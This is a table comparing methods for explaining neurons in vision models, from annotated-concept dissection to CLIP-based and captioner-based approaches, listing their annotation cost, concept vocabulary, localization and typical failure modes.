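| Supervised, with outlined concepts (Network Dissection, compositional explanations) | People must outline every concept. Computing takes an hour for single concepts and can take days for formulas. | Annotated concepts and their combinations | Yes, except for concepts that apply to whole images | The nearest available concept, such as "pool table" in a bird classifier |
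| Supervised, with image labels or object tags (INVERT, Concept Induction) | People must label or tag every image. INVERT takes about an hour per layer. | Annotated concepts, broader categories and their combinations | No | Labels that are too narrow, or that fit the probing dataset by chance |
| Unsupervised, with image-text models (CLIP-Dissect, Linear Explanations with SigLIP) | Minutes to an hour per layer, with no annotation | Any word the user adds to the list | No | A related concept, such as "zebra" for stripes |
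| Unsupervised, with open-vocabulary segmentation | No annotation, but new masks whenever the list changes | Any concept the user types, within the limits of memory | Yes | Wrong masks, such as tanks marked as arcade machines, and poor recognition of patterns |
| Unsupervised, with captioners or language models (MILAN, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA) | An hour to more than ten days per layer, sometimes with fees | Free text | Partly, since some methods use cropped or highlighted regions | Descriptions that are too specific, too vague or missing |
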